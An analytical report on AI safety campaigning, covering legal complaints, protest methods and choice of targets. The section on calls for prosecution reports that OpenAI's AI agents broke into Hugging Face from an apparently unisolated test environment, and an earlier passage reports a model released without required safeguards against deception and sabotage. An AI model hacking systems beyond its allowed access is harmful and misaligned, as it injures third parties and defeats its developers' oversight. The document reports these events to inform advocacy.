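Most research on amicus briefs concerns the US Supreme Court. In *Quality Over Quantity* (2013), Janet Box-Steffensmeier, Dino Christenson and Matthew Hitt studied the Court's cases from 1946 to 2001. They measured each interest group's power by its position in the network of groups that sign briefs together. When one side had many more briefs than the other, the groups' power made little difference. When the numbers were about equal, justices were more likely to side with the more powerful groups.

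Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill (2000) had earlier studied more than 6,000 Supreme Court cases. They found that a side with one or two briefs did somewhat better if its opponent had none, but larger advantages brought no further benefit. The Michigan experiment on phone calls found a similar limit.

Neither study was an experiment. Groups choose which cases to enter, and powerful ones may be good at spotting cases their side would win anyway. For more direct evidence, Paul Collins, Pamela Corley and Jesse Hamner (2015) used plagiarism-detection software to compare briefs with the Court's opinions, and found that justices borrow language from briefs, especially well-argued ones. Borrowed wording shows that somebody read the brief, but the justice may have used it to support a decision already made.

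These findings are a poor guide to cases like Musk's. The Supreme Court decides broad legal questions, receives many briefs and lets any group file one. A trial judge may have to decide what two people promised each other in an email, and outside groups usually know nothing about that. The former employees knew OpenAI from the inside, but the judge still refused their brief. An AI group's best opportunity is probably an appeal on a general question, such as whether a developer is liable for what its AI agents do.

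### Complaints under consumer and safety laws

In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research nonprofit, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model. The center called GPT-4 biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. That July, newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI over data security and false statements about people. The complaint may have helped prompt the investigation, but ChatGPT's mistakes were already well known and European regulators had started their own investigations. The FTC never halted GPT-4, and OpenAI went on to release more capable models.

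Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given campaigners more precise grounds for complaint by legally requiring large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under the law in February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and that OpenAI appeared to have released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that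 it had no definitive test of that ability.

A company that writes an ambiguous promise can pick the reading that suits it after someone complains. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said he didn't think the wording was ambiguous. But only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and his office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating. The allegation led to press coverage and a public explanation from OpenAI, but no known penalty.

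State attorneys general can also sue under ordinary consumer law. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging negligence, deceptive practices and product liability violations. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the state's demands included limits on collecting data from children under 13. Florida's attorney general presented the case as a matter of children's safety, which is much easier to connect to existing law than extinction risk is.

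### Calls for prosecution after the 2026 hacks

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, campaigners had an actual victim to point to. Dozens of groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, soon wrote an open letter asking Congress for an investigation rather than criminal charges, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. FedScoop doubted that a Republican Congress would follow the advice of liberal groups. The Republican senator Josh Hawley did open an inquiry in September, citing recent warnings about existential risk, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. But Hawley had already sponsored a bill on AI risk, so he might have opened the inquiry without the letter.

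State officials moved faster. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the hack, a group of attorneys general sent the company a letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), accusing it of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* put the coalition at 15 states. Later that month Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Alabama Launches Investigation Into OpenAI's Hack of Hugging Face* (2026). There is no public sign that activists prompted either action, and OpenAI's disclosure gave the states enough reason to act.

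A criminal case looks much less likely. The obvious federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers intentionally accessing a computer without permission. Lawmakers and lawyers were still debating in October whether it could apply to AI companies, according to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, from Boston 25 News, reports that some legal experts expect prosecutors to face an extremely high burden, because nobody has shown that the companies designed their models to hack other networks. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models with the intention of committing a crime, a standard that would not cover a company that was merely careless.

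Civil law doesn't always require intent. Jack Nelson, a lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked and is responsible when the tiger attacks. A lawsuit filed in September similarly seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents and asks a court to stop them hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The suit is linked to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit whose lawyer Tyler Whitmer signed both Not For Private Gain letters. The obvious victim is Hugging Face, so standing may be an early obstacle unless the plaintiff can show that it was harmed too.

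### A few lawyers and many volunteers

Legal work takes far fewer hours than a march, but each hour costs much more. If two lawyers each spent 40 hours on an amicus brief, the total would be 80 hours. The 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 spent about 1,200 hours, if each gave four. At $600 an hour, the brief would cost $48,000, or roughly a third of PauseAI UK's annual budget. A group without lawyers willing to work for free can't afford to do this often.

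Volunteers can do some of the work that comes before a filing. The Midas Project made its allegation after comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it appeared to have done, and much of the evidence was public. Volunteers could save dated copies of every developer's safety framework, check each new release against them, and pass any mismatch to a lawyer. This takes slow, careful reading but not a law degree, and SB 53 ensures that there will be more to read. Volunteers could also look for people whom an AI system has harmed, who may have the legal standing that a campaign group lacks.

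Volunteers can also appeal to attorneys general as voters, since most states, including California and Delaware, elect them. Nobody seems to have tested whether letters from constituents influence an attorney general, who has to consider the strength of a case as well as its popularity. Joining other states in demanding information is a smaller decision than suing, so it may be easier to influence. After the next incident, residents of a state that hasn't joined such a coalition could ask their attorney general to join.

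## Organising methods taken from climate, civil rights and anti-nuclear campaigns

AI safety groups have borrowed most of their organising methods. PauseAI took several from books about earlier movements. Pull the Plug, Stop AI and a newer American group called Irreplaceable learned theirs mainly from people who had already used them, often in climate campaigns. All four groups changed the methods they borrowed, and sometimes left out the feature that had made a method work.

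### Moyer's four roles

Bill Moyer, an American organiser, had worked on Martin Luther King's campaign for fair housing in Chicago. In 1978 he went to speak to the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Police had arrested more than 1,400 people at its occupation of the site the year before. Moyer found the activists convinced that they were losing, even though they had made nuclear power a national issue. He developed his Movement Action Plan to show groups like this how far they had come. It describes eight stages of a successful movement and four roles that it needs people to fill.

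PauseAI uses a model of four activist roles. In da Rui and Fournes' version, citizens, including scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and researchers who leave AI companies in protest, make it normal to worry about AI. Reformers work through institutions, as ControlAI does when it briefs lawmakers. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change agents organise the public, and PauseAI claims this role for itself.

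Moyer defined rebels by their tactics, such as sit-ins and blockades. Da Rui and Fournes apply the word to groups that build on general dislike of AI, and say PauseAI's own protests are different because they show how large and serious its constituency is. By this definition, PauseAI can march without counting as a rebel. But Moyer thought movements stall when any of his roles, including the rebel, is missing, while Fournes considers direct action extremely counterproductive. If Moyer is right, PauseAI needs Stop AI or a group like it. His scheme, which Da Rui and Fournes call "a practitioner's heuristic, not a law", can't settle the question because he based it on his own experience and case studies.

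### The whirlwind

In 1961 Nicholas von Hoffman, an organiser in Chicago, saw an unexpectedly large crowd turn out to hear the Freedom Riders, who had challenged segregation on buses in the South. He told his boss, Saul Alinsky, that they should drop their usual plans because this was "the moment of the whirlwind". In *This Is an Uprising* (2016), Mark and Paul Engler use the phrase for a surge of participation, far beyond a movement's regular members, that briefly makes new policies possible.

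PauseAI expects to get a treaty this way, if a movement already exists when the surge comes. It built a rapid-response system and first used it when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, one of its most powerful models. Volunteers said the broadcast was useful. September's surge in sign-ups was a much bigger test, and it came a month before PauseAI expected to run out of money. The idea of the whirlwind is of little use for forecasting, because organisers can always decide afterwards that a disappointing month wasn't a real whirlwind.

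PauseAI trains organisers who then train others. Da Rui and Fournes trace this method to Ella Baker, who helped students found the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee in 1960. They also cite the political scientist Hahrie Han, who distinguishes mobilising members for a single action from developing them as leaders. Marshall Ganz, a civil rights and farm workers' organiser, taught similar methods to Barack Obama's volunteers in 2008. Da Rui and Fournes don't cite him, but Han co-wrote a book about those volunteers, so Ganz may have influenced PauseAI indirectly.

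PauseAI's French chapter has got furthest with this approach. It has more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff, and it launched ten local groups in about six months. PauseAI's chapters have to keep to a common message, however, whereas Baker urged the students to stay independent of older leaders.

### Citizens' assemblies

The members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. They hear from experts, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. Extinction Rebellion demanded an assembly on climate policy. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, helped bring the idea to Pull the Plug, which she also co-founded. Morgan (2026) reports that Roger Hallam, another Extinction Rebellion founder, announced Pull the Plug's online launch.

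Extinction Rebellion partly won its demand for a citizens' assembly. Six UK parliamentary committees commissioned one, and 108 people met over six weekends in 2020, but their recommendations were only advisory and few people heard about the assembly. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. The citizens rated the government's response at about three out of ten.

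Pull the Plug tries to avoid this outcome by demanding that an assembly's decisions bind the government. The coalition behind London's February march asked for binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). The two demands could conflict, since a binding assembly might vote against a pause. A British assembly would also have no authority over companies in California.

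According to Real Media, a group called Assemble organised a model assembly at the end of the march. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". But they had chosen to attend and had just spent an afternoon marching beside PauseAI, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a randomly chosen assembly would decide.

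The demand for a citizens' assembly helps organisers even if no government ever calls one, because an illustrator and a safety researcher who may disagree about which of AI's dangers matters most can still agree that the public should decide.

### Civil resistance and the 3.5% figure

Stop AI's founders brought their methods from other protests. In 2022, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for two weeks outside the Miami-Dade mayor's offices over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to defend abortion rights. After Sam Kirchner's alleged assault and disappearance, some members of Extinction Rebellion began mentoring Stop AI. Morgan describes their "regenerative culture", which encourages activists to look after one another.

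Civil rights sit-ins made their point more directly than Stop AI's blockades do. Black students who asked for service at a whites-only lunch counter were breaking the rule they opposed, so their arrest showed the injustice to anyone watching. People who block OpenAI's entrance have to explain the connection to AI, because they are breaking ordinary laws that they don't object to. The sit-ins were also easy to copy. They began with four students in Greensboro, North Carolina, and spread to more than 50 cities in about two months.

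Stop AI's website says that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly when enough people cooperate. Extinction Rebellion popularised a threshold of 3.5% of the population, which comes from the work of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found that none of the campaigns had failed after peak participation reached at least 3.5% of the population.

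A 2020 update by Chenoweth covered 389 campaigns and found two exceptions to the rule that campaigns succeed once 3.5% of the population takes part. They were Brunei's 1962 revolt and Bahrain's 2011 uprising, in which more than 6% of the population took part and the monarchy survived. Only 18 campaigns had reached the threshold, so the rule rests on 16 successes. Large crowds may not have caused all of those successes, since people are more willing to join when a regime already looks weak. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%, so a movement can succeed with fewer people.

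The figure is a poor guide for AI groups because it comes from campaigns that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. A dictator can fall once soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, but an elected government can refuse to regulate AI and still be obeyed, and campaigners may have to wait years for a chance to vote it out.

In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people. London's march against the Iraq war in February 2003 drew an estimated 750,000 to two million, but Britain invaded the following month. California passed its AI safety law, SB 53, without any crowd of that size. A group that can gather 300 people therefore can't realistically aim for 3.5%, and it doesn't need to reach that figure to get the laws it wants.

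### The freeze

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recommends a different model, the American campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought most people avoided campaigns that involved technical arguments about a single weapon or asked their own country to act alone, and her proposal did neither.

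Local activists put the nuclear freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote, even though Ronald Reagan carried those districts. Later referendums covered about a third of American voters, and the freeze won nearly everywhere. In June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. The coalition included pacifists, retired admirals, trade unions, Catholic bishops and people who wanted to balance the federal budget. They had different reasons for supporting the freeze but could all repeat the same demand.

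The campaign had less success in Washington. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea, and Reagan won 49 states the following year. Neither superpower stopped building weapons. Reagan did soften his language, and in 1987, five years after a million people marched, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The treaty was narrower than the freeze the campaign had sought, and historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves.

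AI campaigners adopted the word "freeze" in the autumn of 2026, but their proposal was vaguer than Forsberg's, which listed what would stop and named both countries that would have to stop it. Demonstrators in Boston planned to call for a national freeze on AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). A national freeze would apply only to the United States, so opponents could object that China would continue developing AI. Stop the AI Race's conditional pause is closer to Forsberg's proposal, although it takes longer to explain.

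### The walkout of 20 October 2026

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 and made the largest attempt so far to use other movements' networks in an AI campaign. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national trade unions. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that some of Irreplaceable's staff came from the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. Sunrise grew out of Momentum, a training programme that Paul Engler helped to found, so the Englers' ideas probably reached Irreplaceable through people rather than a book.

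Most of the 22 partners on Irreplaceable's walkout page were better known for causes other than AI. They included Women's March, Public Citizen, National Nurses United and the Campus Climate Network. The AI groups included Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control, whose director, Jon Warnow, had co-founded 350.org. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US was on the list.

KQED reported that activists held rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses that day. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every rally had been that size, about 1,200 people would have taken part, four times as many as in London's February march. That is only a guess, since turnout surely varied and some campuses may have drawn far more.

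The networks supplied organisers in places where AI safety groups have few members. In Colorado, where Denver7 covered three walkouts, an environmental engineering student led the one at the School of Mines. Local television stations reported on the protests, which they probably would not have done for another march in San Francisco. The national event took place less than two months after Irreplaceable launched, while PauseAI took three years to establish groups in more than 15 countries.

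The partners didn't draw a crowd outside OpenAI, though Stop the AI Race gathered about 150 people in the same city a month later. The walkout was on a Tuesday, which may explain part of the difference. But an organisation can also endorse an event without persuading its members to miss work or a lecture for it.

Protos reported that Irreplaceable was offering coordinators $2,000 a week to oversee student organisers on about a dozen campuses each, and that it aimed to reach more than 100 colleges. Covering 100 would take about eight coordinators, whose pay would total about $16,000 a week. That would use up PauseAI UK's annual budget in about two months.

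Protos, a cryptocurrency news site hostile to Irreplaceable, quotes a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, or fake grassroots activism. Unions and civil rights groups have long paid organisers, so paying them doesn't make a movement fake. The stronger criticism is that Irreplaceable hasn't disclosed its donors. Protos also cites an announcement that said the campaign originated from the Center for AI Safety. This doesn't contradict KQED's account of the founders, but students who thought they were joining a campaign started by climate activists might want to know about it.

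### More people or one message

The October protesters had many complaints. Signs in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The Colorado student mentioned cheating, jobs for programmers and the climate. The Denver crowd gathered outside the state's utilities regulator, and the organiser demanded a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres.

Irreplaceable deliberately campaigns on more than existential risk. It asks for "a say, a stake and a slowdown", and only the slowdown concerns that risk. In *Our Plan*, the group proposes to start with anger about electricity bills, layoffs and children's safety, build a coalition in 2027, make AI an election issue in 2028, and have binding federal rules in place by January 2030. This timetable suits the American election calendar, but it is slow for anyone who, like Jacob Coxon, fears a catastrophe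 this decade.

Supporters of broad coalitions argue that warnings about extinction don't motivate enough people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls extinction the field's "least mobilising frame" and recommends starting with concrete harms. Stop AI also began talking about more than extinction under Matthew Hall, whom it elected leader in 2025, because he thought that very frightened people shut down.

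People who join a campaign for one reason can also care about another. The Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) describes Hunter Glenn, a copywriter who lost his job soon after his employer started using AI. He joined Stop the AI Race's protests and said he was more worried about the threat to civilisation than about jobs. Fight for the Future's *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) shows that a digital rights group can oppose AI companies and still accept their warnings.

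PauseAI's leaders fear that a broad movement would drift from its goals. Among the possible failures they list is being mistaken for opponents of technology in general, an impression they think they could reverse only slowly. PauseAI UK says that having its main demand in its name protects it from the temptation to weaken that demand. The Australian chapter's recruits have mixed motives, which suggests that the risk of drift is real.

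PauseAI says it won't associate with general anti-AI sentiment, but it marched with Pull the Plug and called its second international campaign "AI is not just coming for your job". In France, that campaign attracted six partner organisations and included simultaneous demonstrations in three cities. PauseAI uses unemployment to start conversations about catastrophe, which is close to what the forum post recommends.

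The nuclear freeze campaign suggests that a coalition can hold together if its members agree on a demand, even if their reasons differ. Bishops and budget hawks could vote for the same ballot measure. The October walkout had a shared slogan, but "freeze AI" could mean a halt to training frontier models in one city and a halt to building data centres in another. A governor could satisfy the Denver organiser with a moratorium on data centres in Colorado, but companies could still train their next models in Texas.

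Irreplaceable could have avoided some of this ambiguity. Its page quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who in early September had introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. If every rally had asked its own members of Congress to co-sponsor that bill, each office would have received the same request, whatever signs people carried.

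## Choosing whom to press: companies, legislatures, summits or the public

The October walkout brought protesters to OpenAI's office in San Francisco and to a utilities regulator in Denver, neither of which could have granted a national freeze. Before choosing a target, campaigners can ask whether it can meet their demand, whether volunteers can reach it, whether it needs anything they can give or withhold, and who is pressing it to refuse. No target does well on all four. For example, a chief executive could stop a training run immediately but needs little from volunteers, while most politicians who need their votes have no power to stop one.

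### Companies

An AI company can act faster than any government because its chief executive doesn't have to wait for a vote. Stop the AI Race has a good argument for starting with companies. Only a handful train the most advanced models, and several have offices close enough together in San Francisco that one march can pass them. The group asks for a conditional pause, which a company can promise without falling behind its rivals. Persuading half a dozen executives also looks easier than persuading a majority of Congress.

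A company depends most on its staff, and marchers can speak to them outside the office. But its investors want growth, and its competitors will take any customers it loses by slowing down. Promises to pause if other developers do also depend on Chinese companies, which a march in San Francisco won't reach. Even if every American company made the promise, training would continue until somebody could verify that the Chinese companies had stopped, which would almost certainly require governments. The promises might be most useful in persuading those governments. A lawmaker who worries about ruining a national industry has less reason to worry once the industry's leaders have said they would accept a pause.

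### Legislatures

A legislature can order every company in its territory to stop, so none has to stop before the others. But its authority ends at the border. Parliament could regulate Google DeepMind's work in London, but the company could train its models abroad. Congress has authority over most of the leading developers but not over China's.

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is the most ambitious attempt to work through democratic institutions. According to lgonza and a co-author, ControlAI designs policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It then tries to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups, and asks each to take a public position.

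Under this plan, ControlAI doesn't have to guess which politicians will matter, and politicians who have taken a public position can't quietly drop it. The plan has worked well with backbenchers (members of Parliament who hold no government post), who supplied many of the 125 signatures ControlAI had by May 2026, but hardly at all with ministers.

### Ministers and backbenchers

British ministers disclose their official meetings, and lgonza and a co-author counted those about AI from October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530 with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The science and technology department, which leads on AI, held 314 of the industry meetings, or nearly five a week, and none with ControlAI. Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had also each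 hired three lobbying firms.

The comparison is lopsided, as the assessment acknowledges, because it sets the industry's main channel against one that ControlAI rarely used. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings with parliamentarians over about the same period, but MPs don't have to disclose such meetings, so nobody knows how many the industry held. The 530 meetings also involved more than 50 organisations, and the average of roughly ten each is a fairer figure to compare with ControlAI's one meeting. Many of the 530 meetings may have concerned investment or data centres rather than the control of advanced AI. But the count leaves out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' advisers, so the industry had more access than the count shows.

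These figures are a reason for a small group to start with backbenchers, since fewer companies compete for their time. They also help explain why lobbying backbenchers has produced no law. In Britain, ministers decide whether the government introduces an AI bill, and they can usually defeat an amendment they dislike, so a backbencher is most useful for getting answers from a minister.

By May 2026, the committee that allocates backbenchers' debating time had approved a further debate on advanced AI, and a minister normally replies to such debates. When the MP Iqbal Mohamed won a chance to question ministers in the Commons, he asked PauseAI UK for suggestions.

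Most ministers are also MPs with constituents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, represents the Vale of Glamorgan in Wales, and residents there can ask to see him as their MP. Google's lobbyists can't do that unless they live there. PauseAI UK has about 100 reliable volunteers nationwide and may have none in his constituency, but recruiting a few there could help more than adding the same number to a London march.

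### Summits

A treaty needs several governments to agree, and a summit brings them together. PauseAI argues that a treaty is the only way to achieve a true pause, and points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The group's original goal was to persuade one government to host a summit on AI safety.

Britain announced such a summit five weeks after PauseAI's first protest, and held it at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 countries attending signed a declaration acknowledging the risks of AI, including problems of control. The protest probably had little influence on Britain's decision. Only a handful of people took part, and in those same weeks the heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction.

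Before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, PauseAI protested to get ministers to attend and start negotiating a pause. The summit produced no such negotiations, but 16 companies signed voluntary safety commitments. PauseAI UK later used those commitments against Google DeepMind in its mock trial and open letter. Although the commitments were unenforceable, they gave campaigners something specific to hold the company to.

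#### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting an "AI Action Summit" and dropped the word "safety". PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed protests in 18 cities, from Paris and New York to Kinshasa and Melbourne, although two still lacked details. PauseAI wanted governments to make safety the focus, work on treaties against existential risks, and plan international bodies to enforce those treaties. In its petition, *Make AI safety the focus at the Paris AI Action Summit*, it asked the organisers for more time on safety.

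The organisers of the Paris AI Action Summit didn't make safety the focus. Table.Media's *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) reported on the opening day that new regulation wasn't on the agenda. In the final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), governments praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but didn't mention extinction, losing control of AI or a treaty to restrain it.

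About 60 countries and international bodies signed the statement, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal adequately with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

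No evidence links Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration to the protest, although the refusal seemed to match what the British protesters wanted. Baird and Miller, in *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, had asked the government to do better than the French and discuss the threat of extinction. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the refusal might show a willingness to defend the work begun at Bletchley. But the government's explanation didn't mention extinction, and Britain may also have preferred not to sign without the United States.

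#### New Delhi, February 2026

For the next summit, PauseAI relied more on messages sent in advance. This was sensible because delegates usually arrive with instructions from home. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) offered a petition and a tool for emailing the officials who shape each country's position. It called for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful systems before release, international oversight with enforcement powers, and binding commitments.

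The petition had reached 1,000 signatures four days before the summit week began, according to PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026). A separate PauseAI Australia petition appears to have closed with 6,796. PauseAI promised to publish how many people had taken part and how many policymakers they had contacted, but Da Rui and Fournes later reported only "thousands" of emails across fourteen countries and "thousands" of signatures. If there were 5,000 emails, that would average about 360 per country.

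The governments granted none of the three demands. The declaration, as posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "binding" only in "non-binding". On safety, governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that AI companies' new commitments at the summit were voluntary too. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* reports that Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed loss of control and other risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left these risks out.

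The embassy lists 89 countries and organisations as endorsing the declaration, including Britain, the United States and China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 88. Both figures are well above the Paris total, but governments more readily endorse a text that commits them to nothing.

The campaign might have influenced delegates without changing the text, but it had little chance of influencing the countries that mattered most. PauseAI's email tool covered thirteen countries, with a German version on the way. It didn't cover India, which set the agenda, or the United States or China.

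The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, according to Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. Campaigners who want it to cover a treaty would do better to approach Swiss officials while they are drafting the agenda than to protest during the summit. They would also need supporters in Washington and Beijing, since a host can put a treaty on the agenda but can't make either government negotiate.

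### The public

A large, visible group of concerned voters would make it safer for a politician to support a treaty or call for a pause. Da Rui and Fournes compare politicians to fund managers, drawing on Fournes's time in finance. A fund manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market, but one who loses money alone loses clients. Politicians have a similar reason not to be the first to call for a pause.

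The public is also easy to reach, and a movement needs people's time more than their money. PauseAI UK tries to organise people who are already worried about AI, and relies mostly on others and on AI's progress to persuade the rest. The industry can spend far more on advertising, but an advertisement is unlikely to put off someone who attends a local group every month.

In the replies, a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, citing the American government's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, which no visible movement had asked for. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never move without a constituency. He argued that one executive can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly, whereas a change in public expectations can outlast an administration. That is a good argument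 about how long a policy lasts, but it also means that a few well-placed advisers may achieve a first step sooner than a movement could. CeSIA's commenter suggested using opinion surveys to show legislators that the public cares. Surveys cost much less than a movement, but they don't supply people who will phone an MP's office the following week.

Another commenter had not donated to PauseAI because it doesn't operate in the United States or China. He guessed that American advocacy was three times as likely as Australian advocacy to result in a treaty, though he had no evidence for the ratio. A PauseAI Australia volunteer replied that a coalition of smaller countries could offer a compromise that neither superpower would see as surrender. Such a coalition might help once both superpowers want a deal. Until then, for a donor who accepts the guess, Australian work is worth funding only if the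 same money buys at least three times as much advocacy there. PauseAI's low costs make that possible, but nobody has measured how much advocacy the money buys.

### Before or after a disaster

Campaigners also have to decide when to press. They can spend volunteers' time on current bills and summits, or build an organisation that is ready for the weeks after an AI disaster, when politicians may accept demands they had dismissed. PauseAI's leaders favour preparation because this period, which they call the whirlwind, may end before a new group can organise.

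PauseAI UK says one of two ways it could succeed is by becoming a special interest group with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, modelled on America's sugar lobby. Each MP would have 20 volunteers in their constituency who email the office and come to meetings together. After a serious but survivable AI accident, the volunteers would contact every major newspaper and protest daily wherever the prime minister went.

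Twenty volunteers in each of 650 constituencies would actually be 13,000 people. If the 100 reliable volunteers doubled every seven months, the growth rate PauseAI UK once gave for its protests, they would reach 10,000 in just under four years. Michaël Trazzi started from five to ten highly active volunteers and estimated it would take about six years. Joseph Miller replied that growth would depend on AI's progress rather than on how much time had passed, so his estimate of a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 has no date.

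By Trazzi's figures, the other scenario, the million-strong march after a disaster, has a 0.5% chance of leading to negotiations; by Miller's, it has about a 7.5% chance. Neither figure accounts for the chance that a million people would have marched without PauseAI UK, or that Britain would fail to bring the United States and China to an agreement. If PauseAI UK made the difference in one case in ten, and British negotiations led to a treaty in one case in ten, the chance of the group bringing about a treaty this way would be 0.005% by Trazzi's figures and about 0.075% by Miller's. Someone who thinks a treaty would prevent extinction might still pay £100,000 a year for either chance, but they should compare it with what the same money could do elsewhere.

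Miller thought the better question for a donor was how much larger the protests would be with funding than without it. This question is easier to answer, but the answer shows what the funding is worth only if larger protests lead to a decision.

Even if Miller is right that a suitable disaster has a 30% chance of happening, a group that did nothing but prepare for one would probably be waiting for an event that never came. If a disaster did happen, it might come too late or be too severe for anyone to respond.

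Much of the work is useful both now and after an accident. A volunteer who meets an MP about this year's bill will know whom to call after an accident, and ministers in a hurry could adapt a clause that ControlAI and Alex Sobel have already drafted. Other preparation, such as keeping staff on call for a surge, has no immediate use. Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI needs $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned, so it can't afford much preparation of this second kind.

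The rush of sign-ups in September 2026 gave PauseAI some practice at handling a surge of recruits. After the next incident, PauseAI could count how many new recruits contact a representative within a week. If few do, hiring someone to phone the recruits would probably help more than recruiting more people.
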